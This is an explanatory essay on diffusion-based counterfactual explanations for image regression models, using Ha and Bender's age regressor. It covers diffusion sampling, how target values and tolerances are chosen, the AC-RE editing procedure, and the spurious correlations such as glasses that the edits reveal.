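# Counterfactual explanations for image regression models: diffusion-based edits and the spurious correlations they reveal

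## Image regression models, counterfactual explanations and diffusion models

An image regression model, or regressor, is a trained model that takes a picture and returns a number, such as a person's age from a photograph, the density of breast tissue from an MRI scan, or the severity of a fracture from an X-ray. Suppose a regressor predicts an age of 20 from a photograph of a face, and we want to know what would have to change in the photograph for it to predict 80. Deep wrinkles would be a more reassuring answer than a pair of glasses, since wearing glasses doesn't make a person older.

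A counterfactual explanation of an image model's prediction is an edited version of the image that changes the prediction, such as a face edited until the model predicts an age of 80. Most research on such edits concerns classifiers, which sort images into classes such as "young" and "old" rather than predict a number. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) extended the approach to regressors using diffusion models, a family of image generators. Their age model is a convenient running example because anyone can look at an edited face and form an opinion about it.

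### An age regressor built from a classifier

Ha and Bender built their regressor from the face classifier that Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) had examined in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, a DenseNet convolutional network that recognises attributes such as age group and smiling. They replaced its last layer with a fully connected layer that has a single continuous output, and trained only that layer, keeping all the other weights frozen. The resulting regressor is roughly a weighted sum of features that the network had already learned for a different task. It can therefore use only cues that the frozen layers carry, and it may inherit odd ones.

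How much the frozen part matters is visible in a comparison by Lin, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *FP-Age*, a paper on age estimation. They froze a series of ready-made networks and trained a small age network on top of each. With features from general object recognition the predictions missed the true age by more than 7 years on average. Features from a face recognition network brought the error down to 5.96 years, and features from a network that labels the regions of a face to 4.96. (Their add-on was larger than Ha and Bender's single layer, so the numbers don't transfer.)

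The ages came from IMDB-WIKI, a collection of photographs from the film database IMDB and from Wikipedia. Ha and Bender, citing Lin and colleagues, say they trained on a cleaned version of it, which they say has more than 500,000 faces. But Lin and colleagues count 523,051 images in the original collection and only 287,683 in their cleaned version. Either Ha and Bender trained on the uncleaned collection, or they gave the size of a dataset they did not use. Cleaning matters for the question of shortcuts, as the end of this section explains.

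Ha and Bender cropped the faces and rescaled the ages to between 0 and 1. They then explained the regressor's predictions on a different dataset, CelebA-HQ, which contains celebrity faces at 256 × 256 pixels. These faces are labeled with yes-or-no attributes such as "young", but not with ages, so the predictions can't be checked against recorded ages. The edits can still show what a prediction depends on, even if it is wrong.

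### Counterfactual explanations and heatmaps

A counterfactual explanation (a counterfactual, for short) is an edited version of an input, changed as little and as realistically as possible, for which the model gives a chosen different output. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, trace the idea in machine learning to a 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues, who posed it as an optimisation problem. Let f be the model, x the original input and d a measure of distance. Among all inputs x′ with f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the desired output, find the one with the smallest d(x, x′). For a method that works by gradients, the constraint becomes a penalty, and the quantity to minimise is

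λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term pulls the output towards the desired one, the second keeps the edit small, and λ sets the balance between them. With a classifier, y′ is another class, and the search succeeds once the input crosses the boundary between the classes. A regressor has no such boundary, so someone must choose a target value, which here is 80.

Verma and colleagues give the example of a bank customer, Alice, whose loan application fails. An ordinary explanation is that her credit score was too low. A counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with $10,000 more income, which is something she can act on. Telling her to become ten years younger would be useless, so much of the literature restricts edits to things a person can change. This restriction mostly doesn't apply to the age regressor, because nobody intends to carry out the edit. Its purpose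 is to show the viewer something about the model, and a change that a person can't easily make, such as a wider jaw, is as informative as one they can, such as a new hairstyle.

The more common way to explain an image model is a heatmap, which colours each region by its importance for the prediction. A heatmap shows where the model is sensitive, but not which features it is sensitive to. If the area around the eyes is highlighted, the cause could be wrinkles, darker skin, thinning eyebrows or the frame of a pair of glasses. Lin and colleagues had this problem with their age network, which learns a weight for each region of the face. On average, the region "background" weighed more than "skin". Their software classifies beards, glasses and accessories as "background", and they suggest that such items give hints about a person's age. This is plausible, but the weights alone cannot confirm it.

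An edited image is more specific. If a face gains glasses as the prediction is raised from 20 to 80, the viewer can see that adding glasses goes with a higher prediction. But a counterfactual shows only one of possibly many sets of changes that are together enough to produce the new prediction, and it doesn't show how much each change contributes. If the edit adds glasses and wrinkles and greys the hair, the glasses may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

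### Why gradient descent on the pixels gives noise

One way to find x′ is gradient descent on the pixel values. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Because the network is differentiable, one can compute how the prediction responds to a slight increase in each number, nudge each number in the direction that brings the prediction closer to 80, and repeat. The prediction eventually reaches 80, but the photograph looks the same as before.

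For a small change δ to an image, the prediction moves by about the sum of g_i · δ_i over all the pixel values, where g_i is the slope of the prediction with respect to value i. If every value moves by the same small amount η in whichever direction raises the prediction, the prediction rises by about η times the sum of the absolute slopes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and η is 1/255, a single brightness level, which no one would notice. If 1 on the regressor's scale stands for 100 years, moving the predicted age from 20 to 80 takes a shift of 0.6, and an average absolute slope of about 0.0008 is enough to produce it. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a sketch, but it shows how thousands of individually meaningless changes can together shift the predicted age by sixty years.

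The outcome is an adversarial example, an input whose prediction changes because of a perturbation that means nothing to a person. The objective above allows this. If d measures distance in pixels, the adversarial example is an excellent solution, because it is much closer to the original than any convincingly aged face could be. A better optimiser would not help, because the problem is in the objective.

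Jeanneret and colleagues, who worked with classifiers, point out that the same attack does produce visible, meaningful changes when the classifier is robust, meaning that it has been trained to resist adversarial examples. A regressor could be trained this way too, but such training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images and would produce a different model from the one that needed explaining. Jeanneret and colleagues prefer to leave the model unchanged and restrict the edits.

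Counterfactual edits can be restricted to the data manifold, the small part of the space of all pixel arrays that realistic images occupy. Almost every array of 196,608 numbers looks like television static. Faces occupy a thin region of that space, and following the model's gradient usually leads out of it. Verma and colleagues draw two paths from a data point to the desired output, a short one that leaves the manifold and a longer one that stays on it. They recommend the longer path even though it scores worse on distance. One reason is trust, since an edit unlike anything in the training data provides little evidence of how the model treats realistic inputs. Jeanneret and colleagues add that when an edit introduces unnatural artefacts, it is unclear whether the prediction changed because of the object in the edit or because the image looks unnatural.

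Nobody can write a formula for the manifold of faces, so these methods need a generative model, a network that has learned from many examples what realistic images look like. Earlier work used variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. According to Ha and Bender, these struggle to produce high-resolution images, which is the main reason for the move to diffusion models. Any generator learns what a realistic face looks like from its own training data, so it has biases separate from the regressor's.

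### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the version to start from, known as DDPM.

Take a clean image x_0. At each step t, from 1 up to some last step T, shrink the pixel values a little and add a little Gaussian noise of variance β_t. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is again Gaussian, there is no need to go through the steps one at a time. One can jump straight to step t:

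x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

ε is a single draw of standard Gaussian noise, with one value for each number in the image, and α_t is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t), which falls from nearly 1 towards 0. (Ha and Bender omit the bar that Ho and colleagues write over this α.) As α_t falls, the picture fades, but the overall spread of the values stays about the same because the squares of the two weights sum to 1.

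Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After 100 steps, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise has a weight of 0.32. After 500 steps, the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. After 1,000, the image's weight is 0.006, so practically only noise remains.

Destroying an image this way requires no learning. The learning is in the reverse direction, and the training procedure is surprisingly short:

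1. Draw a training image x_0, a random step t and a random noise ε, and mix them by the formula above.
2. Give the network the noisy image x_t and the step number t, and let it estimate the noise.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the true ε and the estimate.

If ε̂ is the network's noise estimate, solving the mixing formula for x_0 gives an estimate of the clean image, x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t. At high noise levels this estimate is blurry, because many different faces could have produced the same noisy picture and training with squared error pushes the network towards their average. The sampler therefore removes the noise gradually, starting from pure noise at step T. At each step it removes a small part of the estimated noise, then runs the network on the slightly cleaner picture to get a new estimate, until it reaches step 0.

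An existing photograph can be edited by adding noise only up to some intermediate step τ, well short of T, and denoising from there. At step 100 of the schedule above, the position of the head and the broad shapes of the face are still clear, but the noise hides fine pixel patterns. The denoiser then fills in fine detail like that in the real photographs it was trained on. An adversarial perturbation consists of fine patterns, so this process tends to remove it, whereas a wrinkle broad enough to stand out from the noise is more likely to remain. If τ is too small, the adversarial pattern remains, and if it is too large, the result is a different person's face. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, started their edits from an intermediate step like this in what they believe to be the first use of diffusion models for counterfactuals. They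 were also explaining classifiers.

### Random and deterministic sampling

The DDPM sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise after each denoising step, so two runs from the same starting point end in different images. It is also slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) estimated in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that generating 50,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels would take nearly 1,000 hours on a single graphics card of the time, or more than a minute per image. That is too slow for a counterfactual search, which has to run the generator repeatedly.

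Their alternative, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), keeps the trained network and changes only the sampling step. Let s be the step before t, and z a fresh draw of noise. Then

x_s = √α_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_s − σ_t²) · ε̂ + σ_t · z.

The sampler estimates the clean image, adds back most of the estimated noise at the slightly lower level of step s, and then adds new noise of size σ_t. One particular value of σ_t reproduces the DDPM sampler. When σ_t = 0, the sampler adds no new noise, so the starting noise alone determines the final image. Changing σ_t does not require retraining, because the training loss depends only on how x_t relates to x_0, and the mixing formula fixes that relation regardless of σ_t. The sampler can also skip steps, which Song and colleagues found made it 10 to 50 times faster at comparable quality.

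(A reader who checks Ha and Bender's formula for this step will find a variance of 1 per pixel value in it. That must be a slip, since their text calls the process deterministic. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on medical images, gives the same formula with the correct variance of 0.)

For counterfactuals, the more valuable property of a deterministic sampler is that one can run it backwards. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that with the random sampler, one cannot determine which noise map a given image came from, because the noise added during sampling also shaped the result. When σ_t is 0, each noise map leads to one image, so one can reasonably look for the noise map that leads to a particular photograph.

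To see how one finds it, let k_t = √((1 − α_t) / α_t), the ratio of noise to image at step t. The deterministic step then rearranges to

x_s / √α_s = x_t / √α_t + (k_s − k_t) · ε̂.

Going from t down to s means adding a known multiple of the estimated noise, so going up from s to t should mean subtracting the same amount. But ε̂ is the network's estimate for x_t, which has not been computed yet, so one uses the estimate for x_s instead. The two estimates are nearly equal between neighbouring steps, so the error is small, and it shrinks as the steps become finer. Song and colleagues describe this in terms of differential equations. Their update resembles an Euler step, the simplest numerical method for following a curve whose slope one knows at every point, and one can follow a curve in either direction. *Pancreatic Tumor Segmentation as Anomaly Detection in CT Images* (2024) relies on this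 to encode scans, with the proviso that the steps must be fine enough, and *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) calls the mapping "near-invertible", which seems suitably cautious.

So one can encode the photograph of the 20-year-old as a noise map, decode it, and get very nearly the same photograph back. If one changes something between encoding and decoding, any difference in the output beyond the small reconstruction error is due to that change. With random sampling, part of the difference would be due to chance, although this randomness also lets the DDPM produce several different counterfactuals for one face. A raw noise map is hard to edit because it has as many numbers as the image, and none of them corresponds to "wrinkles" or "glasses". The diffusion autoencoder, which one of Ha and Bender's two methods uses, adds a short vector that holds the high-level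 content.

### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data and influences the model's predictions, but is not what the model should measure. Verma and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background, as there had been in the training photographs of wolves.

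"Not what the model ought to measure" covers more than one situation, and for a regressor it helps to keep three apart.

Some features are causally related to the label. In an X-ray, a collapsed vertebra leads a radiologist to assign a high severity grade, so a severity model should respond to it. In age estimation the causation runs the other way, because ageing causes wrinkles, thinner lips and a changed jaw. The direction makes little difference when judging a regressor, and a response to any of these features is legitimate.

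Other features do correlate with age, but only incidentally. Older people wear glasses more often, both in the world and in the dataset, so a model may gain some accuracy by using glasses. But putting on glasses doesn't make a person older, and Ha and Bender found that their regressor predicts a higher age when glasses appear on a face. This hardly matters for estimating the average age of a crowd, but it matters a good deal if the prediction decides whether a particular person may buy alcohol.

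Some correlations are artefacts of data collection and exist only in the dataset. IMDB-WIKI has a likely source of them. Lin and colleagues found that when a photograph contained several people, the face detector used to build the dataset tended to select large, frontal, middle-aged faces, regardless of whom the photograph was meant to show. A picture of a child actor with her parents could enter the dataset as her father's face labelled with her age. If such pictures came mostly from film premieres, a model could learn to predict a lower age when there is a red carpet in the background. The red carpet is a hypothetical example, but the mislabelled faces are real. To measure the effect of cleaning the data, Lin and colleagues trained six age models on 300,000 of the original photographs and again on their cleaned set, then tested both versions on a third dataset. Every model did better after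 cleaning, and the average error of their own model fell from 10.83 years to 6.81. If Ha and Bender used the uncleaned data for their half a million faces, their regressor learned from these errors too. An edited photograph alone would not reveal this, because a feature learned from mislabelled pictures would appear in the edit in the same way as a real sign of age, such as a wrinkle.

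## Choosing the value the edited image should reach

A counterfactual search on a classifier can stop once the image crosses into another class. A regressor has no such stopping point, because its output changes with almost every edit. With the rough figures from the previous section, an average slope of 0.0008 and a scale on which 1 stands for 100 years, raising one pixel value by one brightness level changes the predicted age by a little under three hours. A rule that accepts any different output would accept this edit, even though it could hardly be smaller. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) make the same point about regression in general in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*. Because arbitrarily small perturbations can change a continuous output, the usual definition allows counterfactuals that are too similar to the original to explain anything.

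Someone therefore has to decide which outputs are different enough. Spooner and colleagues describe this as choosing a target set, the set of outputs that count as success. The counterfactuals are all the inputs whose outputs fall in that set. For a classifier, the set is usually every class except the current one, but nothing in a regressor determines where the set begins and ends.

### Minimum changes, bins and open-ended pushes

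The simplest repair is to require a minimum change. If q is the original image, an edited image x counts as a counterfactual when

|f(x) − f(q)| ≥ ε.

If ε is 20 years and a face has a predicted age of 20, the edited face must have a predicted age of at least 40 (or 0 or less, because the condition uses the absolute difference). This turns the regressor into a classifier with two classes, "changed enough" and "not changed enough".

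Spooner and colleagues argue that such thresholds are brittle. Their example has three inputs with a single feature, q < x_1 < x_2, and a model whose output rises with that feature. To put it in terms of age, suppose the model predicts 20 for q, 45 for x_1 and 80 for x_2, and x_2 is much further from q than x_1 is. With ε = 20, the counterfactual is x_1. With ε = 30, x_1 falls five years short, so the counterfactual is x_2. Raising the threshold by ten years therefore raises the counterfactual's predicted age by 35 years and replaces a small edit with a large one. Spooner and colleagues add that there is no way to know beforehand which threshold is better.

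The search in this example jumps to x_2 only if the output rises in steps, as it does in the tree-based model of one of their experiments, or if there are no usable inputs between x_1 and x_2. If the output is continuous and every input in between is available, one of them has a predicted age of exactly 50, and the search would stop there. A milder form of the problem remains for neural networks, whose output is continuous, because a slightly higher threshold can require a much larger edit where the output is nearly flat over a long stretch of inputs. Restricting the search to realistic images may also leave gaps between usable inputs, since few realistic faces are halfway to wearing glasses.

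Another approach is to divide the outputs into bins, such as decades of age, and treat each bin as a class. Methods for classifiers then work unchanged. But the change needed to reach the next bin varies from almost nothing for a face with a predicted age of 29.9 to nearly ten years for one at 20.1. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, object that binning doesn't help with searches within a bin. For example, it can't show what separates a predicted age of 22 from one of 28.

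A class boundary also discards information about the size of a change. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a review mostly of heatmaps and similar methods, illustrates this with a predicted price P and the decision "P is above 1,000". The function P²/1000 passes 1,000 at the same point as P, so both functions always give the same decision, and an explanation of the decision alone could apply to either. Their values still differ. When P is 1,200, for example, P²/1000 is 1,440.

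One can also omit the success criterion and push the output as high or low as possible. According to Ha and Bender, earlier work on counting pedestrians did this. It may be enough to show which features raise a prediction, but the size of the edit then depends on when someone stops the search. Two faces pushed for the same number of steps may end at quite different ages.

### Potentials that peak at a chosen distance

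Spooner and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail threshold with a potential, a smooth function that gives every output a score. For a search that should raise the prediction, the potential they propose is

ρ(y) = z² · exp(−z²), where z = max(0, (y − f(q)) / w).

Here y is the model's output for a candidate input, and w is a positive width that the user chooses. If the output has not risen, z and the score are both 0. The score peaks at about 0.37 when z = 1, where y = f(q) + w, and then falls back towards 0. A search that should lower the prediction uses a mirror-image version of the score, and a search where either direction will do uses the sum of the two.

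The potential behaves better than the threshold in the example above. With w = 20, x_1 scores 0.33 and x_2 scores 0.001. With w = 30, the scores are 0.35 and 0.07. In both cases x_1 scores higher, even though with w = 30 its predicted age is five years below the peak at 50. The preference switches to x_2 only when w reaches about 41. This is reasonable, because the peak is then at the requested age of 61, roughly midway between the two candidates.

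Spooner and colleagues say that potentials resolve the robustness problem, which seems slightly too strong because someone still has to choose w. Potentials do remove the hard cutoff, under which a candidate that misses the threshold by a year counts for nothing. They don't measure the size of the edit, so two candidates with the same output get the same score even if one is far more heavily edited. Any limit on the edit has to come from a separate constraint or penalty.

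Gradient ascent on ρ would also never leave the unedited photograph, because the search starts at z = 0, where the slope of ρ is zero. Spooner and colleagues avoid this problem by using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of f to the inputs tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. Bayesian optimisation also works for models without gradients, but it is much better suited to the four features of a taxi trip, their second test case, than to the 196,608 numbers of a photograph.

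### Targets that no input reaches

There may be no input whose output falls in the target set. Spooner and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, assuming the model is quick to run. It is easy to check a proposed counterfactual by running the model on it. But nobody knows a method that can quickly decide, for every model and target set, whether a counterfactual exists, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

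This result concerns the worst case, so searches on a particular face model may still be fast, and gradient methods often find a counterfactual easily. But it does mean that when a search fails, users have no known general shortcut for checking whether a counterfactual exists.

In the taxi experiment, a brute-force calculation confirmed that some targets were impossible to reach within the permitted changes. The model predicted the duration of taxi trips in New York, and the original input was a one-passenger trip of 0.41 km at 10 a.m. on a Monday in May. The search could add up to two passengers, shift the day by up to two days and the hour by up to two hours, and change the distance within a limit. For a target of 50% more time, with at most three features changing, it found a trip predicted to take exactly 50.0% longer. For a target of 100% more, the best it found was 56.7% under the same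 restriction and 57.9% when all four features could change.

A photograph has too many possible edits to check by brute force. Researchers should at least report the prediction an edit reached alongside the one they requested. If they requested 80 and the edited face reached only 62, the edit is evidence about the change to 62 rather than the change to 80.

### The reference value as a baseline

Ha and Bender take the term "reference value" from Letzgus and colleagues, but the number plays a different part in the two papers. Letzgus and colleagues are concerned with attribution, which means dividing a prediction among the features of the input. One of their examples is the question of why an item is currently valued at 1,200 dollars rather than its usual 1,000. The reference value ỹ is the 1,000, and the quantity to explain is

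g(x) = f(x) − ỹ,

which here is 200 dollars. Each feature gets a share of that amount, in dollars, and with a suitable method the shares add up to the whole.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Letzgus and colleagues imagine an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100, another offers 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. With a baseline of 0, each bidder gets roughly half the credit for the price. If the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the question is why the price is above 1,000, and the bidder who offered 900 deserves no credit for that.

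The method of Letzgus and colleagues explains a prediction relative to a reference value without changing the input. Given a face with a predicted age of 20 and a reference value of 80, it would divide the difference of −60 years over the regions of the photograph and display the result as a heatmap. Given the same two numbers, Ha and Bender edit the photograph until its prediction comes close to 80. Here, "target value" always means the value the edited image should reach, not the baseline for a heatmap.

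Some attribution methods need a comparison input at which g is zero, that is, where f(x) = ỹ. A counterfactual that reaches the target value ỹ exactly is such an input. Letzgus and colleagues warn that there may be many of these inputs and that picking one can bias the explanation. Counterfactuals have the same problem, since many different faces have a predicted age of 80.

### Ha and Bender's target and tolerance

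Let ŷ be the regressor's prediction for the edited image x′, and ỹ the target value. Ha and Bender's basic objective is to minimise

(ŷ − ỹ)²

over x′, and to stop once |ŷ − ỹ| ≤ 0.05, with ages on a scale from 0 to 1. They write the tolerance of 0.05 as a constraint on the minimisation. Taken literally it would be redundant, because at the lowest possible squared error, 0, the constraint holds anyway. Its practical effect is to end the search early.

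Unlike the formula from Wachter and colleagues, this one has no term for the size of the edit. Ha and Bender add such a term in one of their two methods and rely on different restraints in the other. Zhao and colleagues use a decoder that takes the desired value as an input. They define a counterfactual as an input whose output "just reaches" a predefined value, but their algorithm accepts any output within a tolerance. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because a search that moves in finite steps will rarely reach the target value exactly.

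Suppose 1 on the scale stands for 100 years. The face with a predicted age of 20 starts at ŷ = 0.20 and the target is ỹ = 0.80, so the squared error is 0.36. Its derivative with respect to the prediction is 2 · (0.20 − 0.80) = −1.2, which is negative because a higher prediction lowers the error. Multiplying this derivative by the slope of the prediction with respect to each editable number determines the direction in which to change that number. At a prediction of 0.50, the squared error is 0.09 and the derivative is −0.6. At 0.75, the squared error is 0.0025, the absolute error is 0.05, and the search stops.

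The derivative is largest at the beginning, where the potential of Spooner and colleagues has zero slope. The two criteria are otherwise similar. With f(q) = 20 and w = 60, the potential also peaks at 80, and neither criterion drops abruptly.

Since the search approaches the target from below, it will tend to stop near 75, unless the last step carries it further. Similarly, a search from an old face towards 10 will tend to stop near 15. An edit captioned "80" therefore shows a face whose age the regressor predicts to be between 75 and 85, probably at the lower end.

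All these figures in years depend on the number by which Ha and Bender divided the ages, which their paper doesn't give. If it was 100, the obvious choice, the tolerance is five years. If it was the highest age in the data, the tolerance is a twentieth of that age. Their code is public, so anyone who needs the exact tolerance can look up the divisor there.

They chose 0.05 by experiment, as a compromise between getting close to the target and limiting the number of optimisation steps. They note that it is similar to the validation error of their regressors, which makes it a sensible order of magnitude. If the model is typically wrong by five years, forcing a prediction from 79 to 80 takes computing time and adds little to the explanation. The extra steps may also do harm, since they make the search more likely to change the prediction through meaningless detail.

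Ha and Bender set the target age to 80 for every face that CelebA-HQ labels "young" and to 10 for every other face, so that the edited face is clearly different from the original. With these fixed targets, the predicted age must rise by 60 years for a "young" face predicted to be 20 but by only 35 for one predicted to be 45, so the edits are not directly comparable. If the regressor disagreed with the label and already predicted 76 for a "young" face, the stopping rule would accept the photograph unedited. Spooner and colleagues' w instead sets the distance from the current prediction, so one can hold that distance constant across images. A fixed target is better for studying what the model treats as 80, and a fixed distance is better for studying what makes it add 20 years.

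### Near and far targets in practice

A target far from the original prediction produces a visible edit, but many features change at once. Letzgus and colleagues saw a similar effect in heatmaps from an age regressor they trained on about 20,000 faces. When they explained the prediction for a 96-year-old relative to a reference value of 10, every facial feature contributed to the high prediction, but relative to 80, it was mainly the area around the eyes. They conclude that a nearby reference value is often more interesting, and the same reasoning seems to apply to edits. Raising the predicted age from 20 to 80 requires turning a young face into an old one, whereas raising it to 35 may require changing only one or two features.

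Ha and Bender report that large changes in the prediction need large changes in the face, which makes regression counterfactuals harder to keep sparse than classifier counterfactuals. Some of that difficulty comes from the targets, since their regression counterfactuals often have to change the predicted age by several decades, while a classifier counterfactual only has to cross the nearest decision boundary. A target closer to the original prediction should allow a smaller edit.

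Trying only a distant target can hide odd behaviour in a model, as it would have with the taxi model's behaviour on very short trips. To make the predicted duration 10% longer, the search changed only the distance, shortening the trip by 0.31 km. Spooner and colleagues call this unintuitive and suggest that traffic, location or some other confounding factor may explain it. To make the duration 50% longer, the search lengthened the trip by 2.45 km and changed the day and hour, which is much closer to what anyone would expect.

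Far targets can also be revealing. When Letzgus and colleagues raised the reference value from 10 to 80 for an image of a one-year-old, the hairline and hat became more important in the heatmaps. They suggest that the model may associate the hat with a higher age because it resembles white hair. The comparison with 10 would not have prompted this guess. Trying several targets on the same image is therefore better, starting near the current prediction and moving outwards, as Ha and Bender do for one face with five target ages from 10 to 80.

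The tolerance limits how close a target can usefully be to the original prediction or to another target. With a tolerance of five years, the unedited photograph of the 20-year-old already meets a target of 24. Two targets must also be more than ten years apart to keep their accepted ranges from touching or overlapping. For targets of 10 and 20, the ranges are 5 to 15 and 15 to 25, so two edits with different captions could have the same predicted age. Finer steps therefore require a tighter tolerance.

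The target should also differ from the current prediction by more than the model's typical error. If a model misses by five years on average, the difference between predictions of 20 and 22 may reflect little more than accidents of training. Such small differences are hard to interpret from a picture, and the edits that produce them are the hardest to tell apart from adversarial examples. The prediction is still an exact function of the image, though, and an auditor might want to know about accidents of training because they affect the predictions users receive.

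At the other extreme, the target should stay within the range of outputs for which the training data has a reasonable number of examples. Beyond that range, the regressor is extrapolating, so an edit that reaches the target shows how it behaves on images unlike any in its training data. The generator also can't be relied on to draw a convincing face of an age that is rare in its training data. A simple precaution is to count the training images whose labels lie within the tolerance of the proposed target, and to look at a few of them. For Ha and Bender's regressor, this check matters most for the target of 10, because photographs of film actors and other people with Wikipedia pages probably include few ten-year-olds.

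## Editing the pixels with a diffusion model as a filter

Plain gradient descent on the pixels can move a predicted age from 20 to 80 without visibly changing the photograph. Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE), which Jeanneret and colleagues published in 2023, also uses gradient descent, but a diffusion model partly noises and then denoises each image before the model being explained receives it. A perturbation that this process removes can't affect the prediction. Ha and Bender adapted ACE, which explains classifiers, to regressors and called their version Adversarial Counterfactual Regression Explanations (AC-RE).

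### The procedure

Let F(x′) be the filtered version of an image x′, f the regressor and ỹ the target value. AC-RE looks for an x′ that minimises

(f(F(x′)) − ỹ)².

Without the F, this would be an ordinary adversarial attack. For the photograph of the 20-year-old and a target of 80, the procedure is:

1. Copy the photograph. The search edits the copy, x′.
2. Add noise to x′ up to an intermediate level, then denoise it to get the clean image F(x′).
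3. Run the regressor on F(x′). If the prediction is within the tolerance of 0.05, go to step 6.
4. Work out how the squared error responds to each pixel value of x′, by sending the gradient back through the regressor and then through every denoising step.
5. Move each pixel value of x′ by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the error, and return to step 2.
6. Compare the edited image with the original and make a mask of the regions that changed most.
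7. Noise and denoise the image once more, this time keeping the original photograph outside the mask.

(ACE's pseudocode takes the gradient in step 4 only as far as the filtered image, but the accompanying text takes it all the way back to the unfiltered one, which is what the method needs.)

Step 5 is projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack. "Projected" refers to a cap on the total perturbation, which ACE doesn't set. The attack uses only the sign of each slope, so each iteration moves every value by the same amount, however strongly the prediction depends on it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that amount is one brightness level. ACE stops after 50 iterations, so no value in x′ moves more than 50 of the 255 levels.

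The filter draws fresh noise on every pass, so the same x′ gives a slightly different F(x′) and prediction each time. This probably helps the search, because an edit that works for only one draw of noise will tend to fail on the next. But it also means an edit can pass the check in step 3 partly by luck.

### How much noise the filter adds

Ha and Bender reuse the diffusion model and settings of Jeanneret and colleagues. The model has 500 steps between a clean face and pure noise. To save computation, Jeanneret and colleagues "re-space" the steps, running the network at only 25 evenly spread noise levels. The filter adds noise up to the fifth of these levels (τ = 5) in a single jump, then removes it in five denoising steps. Ha and Bender describe this as "25 steps to noise and 5 steps to de-noise the image", but 25 is the length of the whole shortened chain. Adding noise for all 25 steps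 and removing it for only five would leave most of the noise in the picture.

Re-spacing matters because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Reaching the same depth on the full chain would take about 100 runs of the network, with the intermediate results of all of them kept in memory. Re-spacing does make the image somewhat worse.

If the model's noise schedule has the same shape as that of Ho and colleagues, then at this depth, a fifth of the way along, the image has a weight of roughly 0.81 and the noise a weight of roughly 0.58. On the usual pixel scale of −1 to 1, that noise has a standard deviation of roughly 75 brightness levels, far larger than an adversarial perturbation of one level per value.

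Someone who knew the perturbation's exact pattern could still detect it by correlating the pattern with the noisy image. The perturbation covers 196,608 values, so the noise mostly averages out, and the signal would stand nearly five standard deviations above it. A wrinkle that darkens 100 neighbouring pixels by 40 levels stands out about equally well, at more than four standard deviations in a single colour channel. The denoiser has learned what wrinkles look like from real faces, but nothing in its training would lead it to restore the adversarial pattern. The layout of the face survives because outlines and large areas of light and dark extend over thousands of pixels, and because the denoiser's training data contains many like them.

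*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) calls this partial noising "perturb-and-denoise" and describes it as the standard approach in diffusion-based work. Jeanneret and colleagues chose the noising depth by eye, so that a filtered photograph looked like the original and the classifier put both in the same class. For a regressor, the equivalent check is that filtering alone changes the predicted age by much less than the tolerance.

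The filter makes meaningless perturbations harder to find but can't rule them out. The search has access to the gradients of both the denoiser and the regressor, so it can look for small changes that the denoiser turns into whatever texture the regressor is overly sensitive to.

### The mask and the repainting

Only the filtered image F(x′) has to look realistic, so the edited image x′ may look unrealistic. Jeanneret and colleagues found artefacts in their unrefined edits. Denoising the whole image removed the artefacts but also changed other features, such as the hair in an edit meant to change a smile. Steps 6 and 7 deal with both problems.

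To make the mask, ACE adds up the absolute differences between the edited and original images over the colour channels and divides by the largest difference. It then spreads each difference over a 15 × 15 pixel square and keeps the pixels above a threshold. For age on CelebA-HQ, the threshold was 0.15 or 0.05, depending on the distance penalty. Ha and Bender say they kept ACE's settings, but AC-RE has no such penalty, so it is unclear which threshold they used.

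The repainting adapts RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of a picture. At each noise level, the algorithm builds a collage with the edited image inside the mask and the original photograph, noised to the same level, outside it. The network then denoises the whole collage, so it can smooth the seam between the two parts, which simply pasting the edit into the photograph would not do.

In a test on an age classifier, this refinement reduced the average number of altered facial attributes from 3.76 to 2.94, while the share of edits that changed the predicted class stayed above 99%. But when Jeanneret and colleagues denoised the edits with the full chain instead of the shortened one, and without a mask, that share fell to 93.5%, evidently because the edits were tuned to the filter used in the search.

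A shift in the prediction during refinement matters more for a regressor than for a classifier, because the prediction has to land within a narrow range rather than anywhere beyond a boundary. AC-RE checks the tolerance before the refinement, which then draws new noise and discards the changes outside the mask. A face whose prediction reached 75 during the search could therefore end up at 71, so the reported prediction should be the one for the final image.

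The refinement also alters photographs that need no edit. When Ha and Bender set a target age of 20 for a face already predicted to be 20, AC-RE still made minor changes. The refinement runs regardless of the prediction, and noising and denoising redraw fine detail. The mask does little to prevent this because its threshold is relative to the largest difference, so even very small differences can produce a mask. Such an edit is a useful control because it shows what the procedure changes when the prediction already matches the target. Similarly, Ha and Bender's difference maps compare each counterfactual with a reconstruction of the photograph rather than with the photograph itself.

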